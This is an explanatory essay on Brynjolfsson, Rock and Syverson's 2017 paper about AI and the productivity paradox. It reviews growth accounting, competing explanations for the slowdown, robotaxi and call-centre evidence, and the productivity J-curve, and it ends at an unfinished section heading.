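# Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on AI and the modern productivity paradox

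## The puzzle in 2017 and three explanations the authors doubted

Productivity growth, the rise in what an economy produces from a given amount of work and equipment, is the main long-run source of higher living standards. In 2017 it was slow in nearly every rich country, even though artificial intelligence was improving fast. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) asked how both could be true. Erik Brynjolfsson directed MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Daniel Rock was a doctoral student at MIT, and Chad Syverson taught economics at the University of Chicago's business school.

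Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson presented a draft at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) workshop in September 2017. The NBER issued the paper later that year as Working Paper 24001. A slightly revised version (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson 2019) is chapter 1 of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, followed by a short comment from the Harvard economist Rebecca Henderson. MIT Sloan Management Review published a condensed version for managers, *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox*.

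### Two measures and an old paradox

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) also accounts for capital. TFP growth is output growth minus the measured growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income.

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of hours)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, hours by 1% and the stock of buildings and machines by 4%, and workers receive 70% of all income. Labour productivity then grows by 2%, and TFP by 3 − (0.3 × 4) − (0.7 × 1) = 1.1%. The remaining 0.9 points of labour productivity growth come from capital deepening, an increase in capital per hour worked. TFP growth is also called the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, who set out the method in 1957. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance", because as a residual it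 includes every error in the other terms as well as new technology and better management.

The paradox also comes from Solow, who remarked in the *New York Times Book Review* in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US labour productivity growth did slow, from 2.7% a year between 1947 and 1973 to 1.5% a year between 1974 and 1994, according to *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016). Growth then rose to 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004, a revival that economists commonly credit to information technology, and the Solow paradox seemed resolved.

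By 2017 Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought the productivity paradox had returned. Their technological evidence came mostly from machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs instead of following rules written by a programmer. On ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million labelled photographs, the best programs mislabelled over 30% of test images in 2010, under 5% in 2016 and 2.2% in 2017, while people mislabel about 5%. Error rates on a standard set of recorded telephone speech had fallen from 8.5% to 5.5% in a single year, and a neural network had matched 21 board-certified dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer. Worldwide investment in private AI companies had also risen, from $589 million in 2012 to more than $5 billion in 2016.

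Productivity growth, however, had slowed. US labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the rate of the preceding decade. Of the 29 other countries for which the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, had compiled data, 28 also slowed down. Average growth across the 29 fell from 2.3% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.1% in 2005–2015. Leaving out the financial crisis years of 2008 and 2009 changes little, as 28 of the 30 countries still show a slowdown. Both total factor productivity growth and capital deepening had slowed.

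The authors considered four explanations for the paradox. Hopes for the new technologies might be false. The gains might be real but missing from the statistics. A few firms might be capturing the gains and wasting much of them in competing for them. The authors favoured the fourth explanation, that the gains might take years to arrive.

### False hopes

One possible explanation was that the technologists were wrong, and AI would prove useful in some industries but have a negligible effect on the economy as a whole. The authors conceded that other technologies had fallen short of expectations. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, supersonic passenger jets were introduced and then retired, and people had been predicting for sixty years that fusion energy was twenty years away. Marvin Minsky had also wrongly predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially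 solved "within a generation".

The best-known economic case for pessimism belongs to Robert Gordon of Northwestern University. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, forecast that US labour productivity would grow by 1.3% a year for the 25 to 40 years after 2007. His reasoning did not require innovation to falter in the future, because on his reading it had already faltered. Productivity grew by 2.36% a year in the eight decades before 1972, on the strength of inventions made between 1870 and 1900, and by 1.59% a year afterwards. The computer and the internet managed only a short revival, from 1996 to 2004, after which growth dropped back to 1.33%. He expected stagnating educational attainment to weigh on it further, and he saw little in driverless cars or big data to offset that. Nor did he accept that technology is beyond forecasting; he produced five sets of predictions,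 the earliest from 1863, that had anticipated many of the important inventions of the next 50 to 100 years. Tyler Cowen had argued in 2011 that Americans had already picked the low-hanging fruit. (Gordon and Brynjolfsson later made a bet on the matter.)

Official forecasts had also become more pessimistic. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares projections for the US Congress, lowered its ten-year forecast of labour productivity growth from 1.8% a year in 2016 to 1.5% in 2017. That cut of 0.3 percentage points implied that after ten years the economy would be smaller than previously forecast, by the equivalent of almost $600 billion in 2017.

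Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in part with rough calculations in which a handful of existing technologies would raise growth noticeably. They also attacked the habit of projecting a slow decade forward. For this they used a regression, a statistical procedure that fits a line through pairs of observations. Each pair consisted of average productivity growth over ten years and average growth over the ten years before that:

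growth in a decade = constant + b × growth in the previous decade

If b were 1, an extra percentage point of growth in one decade would go with an extra point in the next, and if b were 0, growth in one decade would not help predict growth in the next. They estimated b for labour productivity, for TFP, and for a version of TFP that corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines over the business cycle. According to the September 2017 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the data are the annual US series from 1948 to 2016 that John Fernald of the San Francisco Federal Reserve maintains.

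| Measure | Estimate of b | Standard error (one-year correction) | Standard error (clustered by decade) | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 0.0857 | 0.177 | 0.284 | 0.009 |
| TFP | 0.136 | 0.158 | 0.241 | 0.023 |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | 0.158 | 0.187 | 0.362 | 0.030 |

For labour productivity, growth in one decade accounts for less than 1% of the variation in growth in the next (the R-squared). With the estimated constant of 1.949, the fitted line predicts growth of about 2.06% a year after a decade at 1.3%, and about 2.19% after a decade at 2.8%, so the forecast hardly depends on the previous decade's growth. The authors concluded that past growth is "barely predictive at all".

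That is more than the regression can support. Its 50 observations are not independent, because the ten-year windows move forward one year at a time and each shares nine years with the next. Sixty-nine years of data contain only six complete, separate decades, which make five adjacent pairs.

Overlap of this kind makes an estimate look more precise than it is. With a correction that lets errors carry over by one year, the standard error for labour productivity is 0.177, and the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about −0.26 to 0.43. Clustering by decade, which allows for any pattern of dependence within a decade, raises the standard error to 0.284 and widens the interval to between −0.47 and 0.64. In an appendix, the authors let errors carry over by up to ten years, which better matches the ten-year windows, and get a standard error of 0.278. Even these wider intervals are probably too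 narrow, because the formulas assume many more independent decades than are available.

The data are therefore compatible with a slow decade predicting another slow one fairly strongly, and also with its predicting a fast one. They do count against extrapolating one for one, because all of these intervals exclude 1, but even this calls for some caution, since estimates of persistence tend to be too low in short series. The regression gives reason to doubt a forecast based on the last ten years alone. It doesn't show that those years carry no information, because a test with only about five pairs of decades could miss a real relationship.

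Crafts and Mills (2017) give the authors some support using a different method. In *Trend TFP Growth in the United States*, they took Fernald's series at quarterly frequency and separated a slowly changing trend from short-lived noise. They found that a forecaster who used only the previous 20 or 25 years of data to predict TFP growth over the next ten would have missed every major turn, including the slowdown in the 1970s, the revival about twenty years later and the weakness that followed. Past growth was a tolerable guide to the underlying trend, which they estimated from the full record to have fallen steadily from about 1.5% a year in 1967 to about 1.0% in 2016. Because their data come from the same source as the regression's, these results are not independent evidence.

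Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity in many countries and periods rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. The size of these increases changes only rarely, as it did around 1650, 1830 and 1930. He reports that a model based on this pattern produces useful long-term forecasts. If he is right, part of the unpredictability in the 2017 regression comes from looking at percentage growth over too short a span.

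The regression is evidence against forecasters who assume that a decade of poor growth will be followed by another. The Congressional Budget Office came close to assuming this. Crafts and Mills describe its TFP projections as extrapolations of the recent past with occasional adjustments. But the regression does not refute Gordon, who claimed that average growth had dropped once, around 1972, and had stayed low apart from an eight-year interruption. That pattern can easily leave neighbouring decades only weakly correlated. His forecast depends on whether AI resembles electricity or e-mail, which no regression on past growth rates could settle.

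### Mismeasurement

Another explanation is that hopes for the technology are sound but the statistics may miss its benefits. Gross domestic product (GDP) values goods at their market price. Search engines, social networks and phone maps are often free to users, so hours of daily use add almost nothing to measured output. Statisticians can also overlook improvements in a product's quality, which leads them to overstate price growth and understate the growth of real output. On this view, the productivity gains from digital technology had already happened, and the slowdown was partly or wholly an illusion.

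Official statistics have always missed a great deal. Gordon gives the example of motor vehicles clearing horse manure from city streets, a gain that GDP never recorded. Mismeasurement can therefore explain a slowdown only if it got worse at about the time growth fell, and by a large enough amount.

Before the joint paper, Syverson had calculated how large that amount would have to be. Productivity growth across the whole economy after 2004 fell short of its earlier pace by about 0.324% a quarter. Compounded over the 43 quarters to the autumn of 2015, the shortfall comes to 15% of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year. That is $8,400 for every person in the United States, all of it from benefits that would have to be new since 2004. Syverson then checked this figure in four ways and published a revised version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2017.

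Across countries, Syverson found no relation between the size of the slowdown and the importance of information technology in production or consumption, although the mismeasurement hypothesis implies that the most digital economies should have the most missing output. For the United States, he collected published estimates of what the internet is worth to consumers beyond what they pay for it. The largest, based on a generous value for the time people spend online, was less than a third of the $2.7 trillion in missing output, and most were smaller by a factor of ten or more. He also calculated that if unrecorded output from the digital industries filled the whole gap, their labour productivity would have had to rise by 363% in eleven years.

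His remaining test used an accounting identity. National income and national product should be equal, so if firms were paying workers to make things they gave away, measured income should exceed measured product. It did, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year, but the excess began in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and came from high profits rather than wages. Syverson regarded none of these results as decisive alone, but together they make the hypothesis very unlikely.

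Economists at the Federal Reserve and the International Monetary Fund recalculated US labour productivity growth in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016). They used better price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software, and a broader count of intangible investment (spending on lasting assets without physical form). The corrections raised growth after 2004 but raised growth in 1995–2004 by more, so the slowdown became slightly larger. Official statistics had understated the improvement of computers in both periods, but the error had a larger effect on GDP in the earlier one, when the United States made many more computers domestically. The economists also noted that growth had fallen sharply in wholesale and retail trade and in manufacturing, where output is comparatively easy to measure.

 

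Byrne and colleagues argued that productivity figures are not wrong to leave out people's use of free digital services. Someone who spends an evening on a social network combines a little purchased equipment with a lot of personal time, as they would when watching television or playing football with their children. Economists class this as production outside the market, which can make people better off without making any firm more productive. Byrne and colleagues acknowledged that if technology is improving leisure faster than work, productivity becomes a poorer guide to welfare.

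Later research gives mismeasurement more weight but still attributes only a small part of the slowdown to it. *Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022), a review published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024, attributes about an eighth of the fall in US labour productivity growth to mismeasurement (0.21 of 1.61 percentage points).

### Concentrated gains and wasted effort

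A third possibility is that the gains are real and the statistics are accurate, but only a small number of firms benefit. Firms also use up much of the benefit in fighting over it. Economists call this fighting rent dissipation, and the authors compared it to a gold rush. When a prize is large and exclusive, rivals will spend up to its full value to win or guard it, which leaves little net benefit for society.

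Two of the most profitable uses of AI in 2017 were worth a great deal to the firms that were best at them but added much less to total output. A trading program that reacts a fraction of a second sooner takes a profit that would have gone to a slower trader, and better-targeted advertisements can move a sale from one shop to another.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cited research showing that the gaps in productivity and profit margins between leading and average firms in the same industry had widened. "Superstar" firms were gaining market share, and workers' pay depended increasingly on which firm employed them. They doubted this explanation, noting briefly that economists still disagreed about the aggregate effects of concentration and that unequal gains do not by themselves imply waste, let alone enough waste to cancel the gains.

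The logic of that answer is sound. Average productivity includes the output of the leading firms, so concentration can hold down the median worker's income without lowering the average. The average falls only if firms waste resources or if labour and capital are misallocated. AI investment in 2017 was far too small for waste to explain the slowdown. If all of the $5 billion invested in AI a year earlier had been wasted, the loss would have been about 0.2% of Syverson's $2.7 trillion. The $5 billion omits large technology companies' internal spending, and the hypothesis covers digital technology in general, but the difference in scale is enormous. Waste is a stronger concern for the future, and Henderson (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox"*, expected "a fair amount of dissipative racing" as AI spread.

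Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson offered no test of whether labour and capital were misallocated that was comparable to Syverson's work on measurement. Goldin and colleagues report in their review that concentration and pure profits have risen, and that economists disagree about the consequences. Some think dominant firms grow because they are efficient, while others think barriers to entry protect these firms and they invest too little. Using an existing decomposition of US TFP growth, Goldin and colleagues estimate that slower gains in allocative efficiency, meaning the movement of resources to the firms where they are worth most, account for roughly half of the fall in TFP growth between 1997–2005 and 2006–2014. The estimate depends on contested measurements of how far firms price above cost, and it is not specific to AI. It still implies that misallocation between firms contributed more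 to the slowdown than Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson allowed in 2017.

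## The 2017 argument that the gains from AI would be delayed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues favoured the explanation that firms take years to learn how to use a major new technology, a delay they called an implementation and restructuring lag. AI could therefore be as promising as investors believed, and productivity growth as slow as the statistics showed.

Investors pay for what they expect a technology to earn, whereas productivity statistics measure work that firms have already done. When technology changes at a steady pace, investors' expectations and the statistics roughly agree. But investors can recognise an important new technology's potential long before firms put it to productive use, and until firms do, optimism can coexist with poor statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson expected the most important technologies to have the longest lags because they require the most reorganisation.

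Slow productivity growth in 2017 could not by itself support the view that the gains from AI would be delayed, since one would also expect slow growth if AI were a disappointment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson therefore drew their evidence from the capabilities of existing technology and the history of electricity and computers.

### Drivers and call centres

In 2016, 3.5 million people in US private industry drove trucks, taxis, buses and other vehicles for a living. Suppose that autonomous vehicles let 1.5 million people do the same work. Private employers outside farming had 122 million workers at the time, so they would now need only 120 million to produce the same output:

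122 million ÷ 120 million = 1.017

Output per worker would be 1.7% higher. If the change took ten years, it would add about 0.17 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. By the same method, if AI let US call centres, which employ 2.2 million people, do the same work with 60% fewer, productivity would rise by about 1%, perhaps also over ten years.

The two scenarios were illustrations, not forecasts, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also cited a much more cautious projection by the economist Frank Levy, who expected autonomous vehicles to eliminate about 55,000 long-distance trucking jobs by 2024. Even if both scenarios came true, eliminating more than three million jobs in two of the most obvious places, they would together add only about 0.27 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. That is less than a fifth of the 1.5 points by which growth had fallen.

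The calculation also omits some effects that would raise the gain and others that would lower it. Privately owned cars sit parked 95% of the time, and a driverless car that anyone could summon might carry passengers much more of the day, which would save capital as well as labour. But somebody has to maintain and supervise driverless cars. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson added in a footnote that if people buy little more of a service when it becomes cheaper, spending will shift towards industries where productivity grows slowly, and the overall gain will shrink.

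By late 2026 driverless taxis were an established business, but a tiny one compared with the scenario. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was open to the public in 14 US cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and was giving more than half a million rides a week in November (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. If each car did the work of three full-time drivers, the fleet would replace 12,000 people, or 0.6% of the two million in the scenario. Driverless long-distance haulage had hardly begun, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 900,000 heavy-truck drivers in the US trucking industry in 2025.

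Waymo's driverless cars still needed some human labour and were not fully used. In California between July and September 2026, they drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider, and remote staff stepped in about four times per 100 rides, according to regulators' data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

The best-known evidence on AI in customer support comes from Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. In *Generative AI at Work*, first issued in 2023 and published in 2025, they found that support agents became about 14% more productive when they had an AI assistant. A call centre with that gain could handle the same work with about an eighth fewer staff, far less than 60%. Systems that answer customers without a human agent could save more. In *Customer Service Representatives*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 2.67 million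 Americans in that occupation in 2025, a different group from the paper's call-centre workers, and projects a fall of only 5% by 2035.

### Machine learning as a general-purpose technology

Since individual uses of AI add up slowly, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson put more weight on the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology. They used the definition of the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, under which such a technology is used across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. The steam engine is a standard example. Its most important early use was pumping water out of coal mines, but engineers later used it to develop better factory machinery, steamships and railways. Railways in turn made mass marketing practical and led to standard time, which railway companies needed for their timetables.

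Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson thought machine learning could become equally widespread because so much work involves prediction, in the broad sense of inferring the unknown from the known. A driver works out which way to turn the wheel, and a doctor infers the cause of a patient's symptoms. The authors also cited research by James Manyika and colleagues, who examined 2,000 tasks and estimated that existing technology could automate about 45% of the activities Americans are paid to do.

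Machine-learning programs improve as they receive more examples, and firms collect data as a by-product of ordinary business. Developers can also copy what one machine learns to others. If one driverless car meets an unusual situation, its developer can use the recording to improve every other car in the fleet. In 2017 Waymo's cars drove 25,000 miles a week on real roads. According to Hubbard's figures, they drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, or about a hundred times as many miles per week.

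Some weaknesses take time to fix, even with experience on this scale. Sataua reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 because they kept entering closed construction zones, even after the company had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson considered the capacity to lead to further inventions the most important of the three criteria. Their main example was machine vision. Programs that had once made a mistake about a pedestrian in one video frame out of 30 now made one in about 30 million, which made driverless cars increasingly feasible. Better vision also made new factory robots and medical tests possible. Driverless cars might in turn lead to other changes, such as home delivery so cheap that shops no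 longer needed large car parks.

In 2017 the evidence for these three claims was uneven. Machine learning was clearly improving, but its spread through the economy and most of the inventions that would follow from it were still predictions. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson therefore described AI as a candidate for an important general-purpose technology, although their section heading states without qualification that it is one. The classification is less controversial now, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. But it does not establish how large the gains will be. Computers are also a general-purpose technology, and Gordon complains that they raised US productivity growth for only eight years.

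### Why the gains take time

The gains lag partly because a new kind of equipment has little effect on national output until there is a lot of it. Suppose computers earn their owners 1% of national income and the stock of computers grows by 20% a year. In growth accounting, computers then contribute 0.01 × 20% = 0.2 percentage points to output growth. If they earned 5%, the same growth in the stock would contribute 1 percentage point.

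Computers' share of US business equipment levelled off at about 5% only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. A decade earlier, it had been half that. When Solow made his remark in 1987, computers had only just become common enough for people to see them everywhere. Yet productivity growth did not revive until 1995, several years after the share levelled off, so the time needed to accumulate computers cannot fully explain the delay.

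The other reason is complementary investment, the spending on training, new processes and reorganisation that a technology needs before it raises productivity. In their condensed article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson gave the examples of factory redesigns for electricity and interstate highways for the combustion engine. Firms have to discover which complements they need before they can invest in them, so this usually takes longer than building up the equipment.

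Factory electrification involved both kinds of delay. The economic historian Paul David found that at least half of US manufacturing plants had no electricity until 1919, about thirty years after the industry began to adopt the modern form of alternating current. At first, plants adopted electricity only to get cheaper power. They replaced the central steam engine with a central electric motor and left the rest of the factory mostly unchanged.

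The larger gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around a single source of power, which made efficient assembly lines possible. This layout took up to thirty years to become common, though it seems obvious today. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explained the delay with earlier research by Rebecca Henderson. Established firms organise themselves around their current methods, and become so good at them that they fail to see the value of new ones or cannot absorb them. For a factory with decades of experience of steam, electricity was at first only slightly better, and switching meant throwing much of that experience away.

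Computers produced a similar pattern inside firms. In a 2003 study, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared changes in firms' computer investment with changes in their productivity. The gains from computers were small over one-year intervals but grew over longer ones, peaking at about seven years. They attributed the delay to the time firms needed to change their business processes. Firms that install large systems to manage orders, stock and accounts, for instance, usually spend several times as much on training and redesigning work as on the hardware and software.

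The data covered 1987 to 1994, so seven years was the longest interval Brynjolfsson and Hitt could examine, and the gains may have kept rising after it. Errors in the data may also explain part of the pattern, because they obscure one-year changes more than seven-year changes. The result still fits what is known about the cost of installing such systems, and it is the closest thing in the chapter to a direct measurement of the lag.

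Many firms never complete the change. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson cited research by Titan Alon and colleagues, which found that firms more than five years old contributed little to US productivity growth as a group because losses at some offset gains at others. If old firms seldom transform themselves, part of the delay is the time new firms take to grow and replace them.

Online shopping is a more recent case of a whole industry having to adjust. In the late 1990s many people expected the internet to transform retailing. They were right about the direction of change, but it came far more slowly than they expected. Online sales made up 0.2% of retail sales in 1999 and were only approaching 10% in 2017. The biggest change in American retailing during those two decades was the spread of warehouse stores and supercentres. Online shopping grew slowly because retailers had to build a distribution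 network and customers had to get used to buying things they had not seen.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson expected driverless cars to follow a similar course. Developers would hire engineers and researchers long before the cars replaced many drivers, and manufacturers would be inefficient while they learned to build a new product. Total employment in making and driving vehicles could therefore rise at first without any increase in trips. The authors' productivity J-curve describes how such investment distorts the statistics.

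### The comparison with 1890–1940

The chapter also compares US labour productivity since 1970 with its course from 1890 to 1940, a comparison Syverson first made in 2013. By 1890 inventors had produced the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, and firms were beginning to use them. Syverson lined up the two periods so that 1915 corresponds to 1995.

| Phase | Electric motors and combustion engines | Computers |
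|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 1890–1915 | 1970–1995 |
| Faster growth | 1915–1924 | 1995–2004 |
| Slowdown | 1924–1932 | After 2004 |
| Second acceleration | 1933–1940, at 2.7% a year | None by 2016 |

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson saw the earlier period as another example of slow growth followed by fast growth. They thought it suggested that a single general-purpose technology can raise productivity in more than one wave, in which case AI might be the second wave of the computer age. They acknowledged that the growth of the 1930s did not guarantee that the pattern would repeat.

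Both conclusions are sound as statements of what is possible, and the historical cases are evidence that a disappointing quarter-century does not rule out later gains. But they are little help in predicting when gains will come. On Syverson's alignment, 1933 corresponds to 2013, so the second acceleration should already have begun by the time the authors were writing, and it had not. The 1930s are also an awkward precedent because the slowdown before 1933 includes the worst years of the Great Depression and the acceleration includes the recovery, when firms brought idle factories back into use. The change in growth therefore cannot all be due to electric motors and engines.

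The historical comparison also has a selection problem, because historians recognise general-purpose technologies by their eventual success. In a sample made up of electricity and computers, the delayed gains always arrive, because the sample leaves out technologies, such as nuclear power, that people once expected to transform the economy and that did not. Estimating the odds for AI would require knowing how many equally promising technologies failed, and nobody has a complete list.

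### How fast will AI spread?

Henderson, in her published comment, agreed that the need for organisational change would delay the gains from AI. She was pleased to see economists take the idea seriously, because about 25 years earlier a journal editor had compared her own paper on it to a claim that the moon is made of green cheese. But she thought Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had underestimated the consequences for society, and she expected AI to spread more slowly than they did.

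Henderson's main example came from accounting. The strategy chief of one of the world's largest accounting firms had told her that the firm planned to hire 75% fewer graduates within four to five years, because AI could take over much of its auditing. This would raise the firm's productivity but leave many graduates without the jobs they had expected. Driving employs far more people than auditing. Henderson argued that governments and communities need time to provide retraining or help with relocation, just as firms need time to reorganise. Without such measures, she argued, a public backlash could sharply reduce the adoption of AI.

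This is a plausible addition to the theory, because the paper's scenarios raise productivity by eliminating jobs. Driverless cars do not yet provide a test of it. Waymo did fall behind its plans. Early in 2026 it expected to reach more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026), and in mid-November it was providing somewhat more than half that. But California regulators imposed the freeway ban on safety grounds, and the fleet is still too small to have caused the layoffs that Henderson feared.

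Andrew McAfee, a frequent co-author of Brynjolfsson's, expects generative AI to spread much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (McAfee, 2026) repeats a forecast he made in *Generally Faster* (2024), a report for Google. According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, he reasoned that the digital infrastructure is already in place, that users need no special computer skills, and that productivity gains appear within weeks. McAfee has a commercial interest in quick adoption, since he, Brynjolfsson and Rock co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses use AI, but his reasons are good. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and wire the building, whereas an office worker with a laptop can start using a chatbot the same day.

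Those reasons apply mainly to the time it takes to build up enough of the technology, and less to complementary investment. McAfee himself, in a passage quoted by MIT Sloan, expects the deepest effects to come when firms use generative AI to redesign entire organisations. The technology could therefore be widely used within a few years even if most of the gains took much longer to arrive.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of gains from AI to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They see this as a reason to investigate whether drug testing could be faster and more efficient, not as a fixed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that in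 fields where mistakes endanger lives, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

Kapoor and colleagues also mention that self-driving cars meet resistance even though they are safer than human drivers. Waymo's record supports them on average safety. The company reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had. The freeway ban is harder to classify, because the regulator was responding to a fault that Waymo had tried and failed to correct. In cases like this, the technology and the institutions around it delay each other, so it makes little sense to call either one the bottleneck.

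The precedents of electricity and computers may overstate the lag, because AI can now write much of the software that firms need in order to use it, whereas electric motors could not redesign factories. Rock told McAfee in early 2026 that he had written 10,000 lines of production-ready code in a day. AI makes software, one of the complementary investments, far cheaper, but it does little to persuade regulators or retrain auditors. Rock still thought generative AI was too young to show up in national productivity statistics.

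## 2018 to 2022: estimating uncounted investment, and a bet on growth

Complementary investment delays the gains from a new technology and also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm pays fifty employees to spend a year redesigning how it handles orders so that it can use a new AI system. The new process will be useful for many years, which makes it an asset, like a new warehouse. But accountants usually treat the salaries as a running cost. Official statistics therefore include the hours the employees worked but leave out what they made, so measured productivity falls. Later, the firm handles more orders with the same staff and equipment. Because nobody recorded the new process as capital, the improvement looks like TFP growth.

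In the 2017 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrated the early stage with driverless cars. According to the Brookings Institution, companies had invested about $80 billion in them between 2014 and 2017, but hardly any customers were using them yet. The investment equalled about 0.44% of US GDP in 2016, spread over three years. If all of it had paid for labour, it would have lowered measured labour productivity by about 0.1% a year.

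Uncounted investment makes measured labour productivity growth too low only while its share of output is rising. If firms devote the same share of output to it every year, measured productivity is too low by the same percentage every year, so its growth rate is correct.

### The J-curve in numbers

For TFP, the chapter gives the error as the difference between two effects:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (rK ÷ Y) × g_K − (zI ÷ Y) × g_I

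K is the stock of uncounted capital and I is new investment in it. A unit of this capital earns r per period and costs z to buy. Y is measured output, and g_K and g_I are the growth rates of the stock and of the investment. The first term covers the output that firms produce with uncounted capital, because statisticians mistake that output for technical progress. The second covers new uncounted capital, which is also output but which statisticians miss.

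An appendix gives figures for a toy economy in which r is 0.12, z is 0.3 and output grows by 5% a period. The errors below are calculated from those published parameters, and their size does not apply to any real country.

| | Period 2 | Period 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncounted capital (K) | 105 | 955 |
| Growth of K | 320% | 30% |
| Uncounted investment (I) | 80 | 220 |
| Growth of I | 433% | −12% |
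| Measured output (Y) | 11,025 | 13,401 |
| Capital term | +0.37 points | +0.26 points |
| Investment term | −0.94 points | +0.06 points |
| Error in TFP growth | about −0.6 points | about +0.3 points |

In period 2 firms are investing heavily but have accumulated little capital from it, so measured TFP growth is too low. By period 6 they have a large stock of uncounted capital and have begun to cut back on investment, and both effects make measured growth too high. The error crosses zero at about period 3 and has almost vanished by period 11. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. The economist Lawrence Summers suggested the name, by analogy with the J-curve in international trade. When a currency loses value, the country's trade balance tends to worsen before it improves, because imports become more expensive before people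 buy fewer of them.

The productivity J-curve shows the error in measured productivity growth over time. The formula gives the same error whether true productivity growth is fast or slow throughout.

### Inferring the missing capital from market values

To apply the idea to the United States, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson needed to know how much uncounted capital there was. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), they proposed estimating it from financial market valuations. If a company's recorded assets would cost $1 billion to replace and investors value the company at $3 billion, the investors must be paying for something else worth $2 billion. They took this to be mainly intangible capital, such as trained staff and well-designed processes. They revised the working paper in January 2020, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the final version as Brynjolfsson, Rock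 and Syverson (2021).

They started with research and development. Using more than 260,000 yearly observations of listed US firms from 1962 to 2017, they regressed each firm's market value on its recorded assets and accumulated research spending. An extra dollar of recorded assets was associated with almost exactly one extra dollar of market value, and an extra dollar of research with between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on what else the regression included. They settled on roughly $2 for research, so each dollar of it seemed to come with about a dollar of uncounted capital.

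They had no comparable data on individual firms for computers, so they borrowed a ratio from a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, in which each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value. Their main calculation used $10, made up of the one recorded dollar and nine dollars of uncounted investment.

The formula also needed a change. Statisticians can rarely observe what capital earns, so they usually assume that it earns whatever is left after wages, and uncounted capital makes that remainder wrong too. The authors corrected for this and assumed that intangible capital grows as fast as recorded capital. The result is simpler than the 2017 version:

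true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (g_I − g_K)

Here η is uncounted investment as a share of all output, including the uncounted part, and g_K is now the growth of recorded capital. Suppose measured TFP grows by 1% a year, uncounted investment makes up 5% of output and grows by 10%, and recorded capital grows by 3%. True TFP growth is then (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 7) = 1.3%. If growth in uncounted investment slows to 3% a year, true TFP growth is 0.95%, slightly below the measured 1%, even though uncounted investment is still 5% of output.

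This explains why correcting for research, despite its size, has little effect on TFP. American firms have invested in research at a fairly steady rate for decades, and correcting for the capital that comes with it lowers the level of TFP at the end of 2017 by only 1.6%. The correction for computer hardware raises the level by 3.2% at the end of 2016. The correction for software raises it by 12.4%, because software investment has grown faster than other investment for most of the time since the 1990s. With all three corrections, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put TFP 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

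### Does uncounted investment explain the slowdown?

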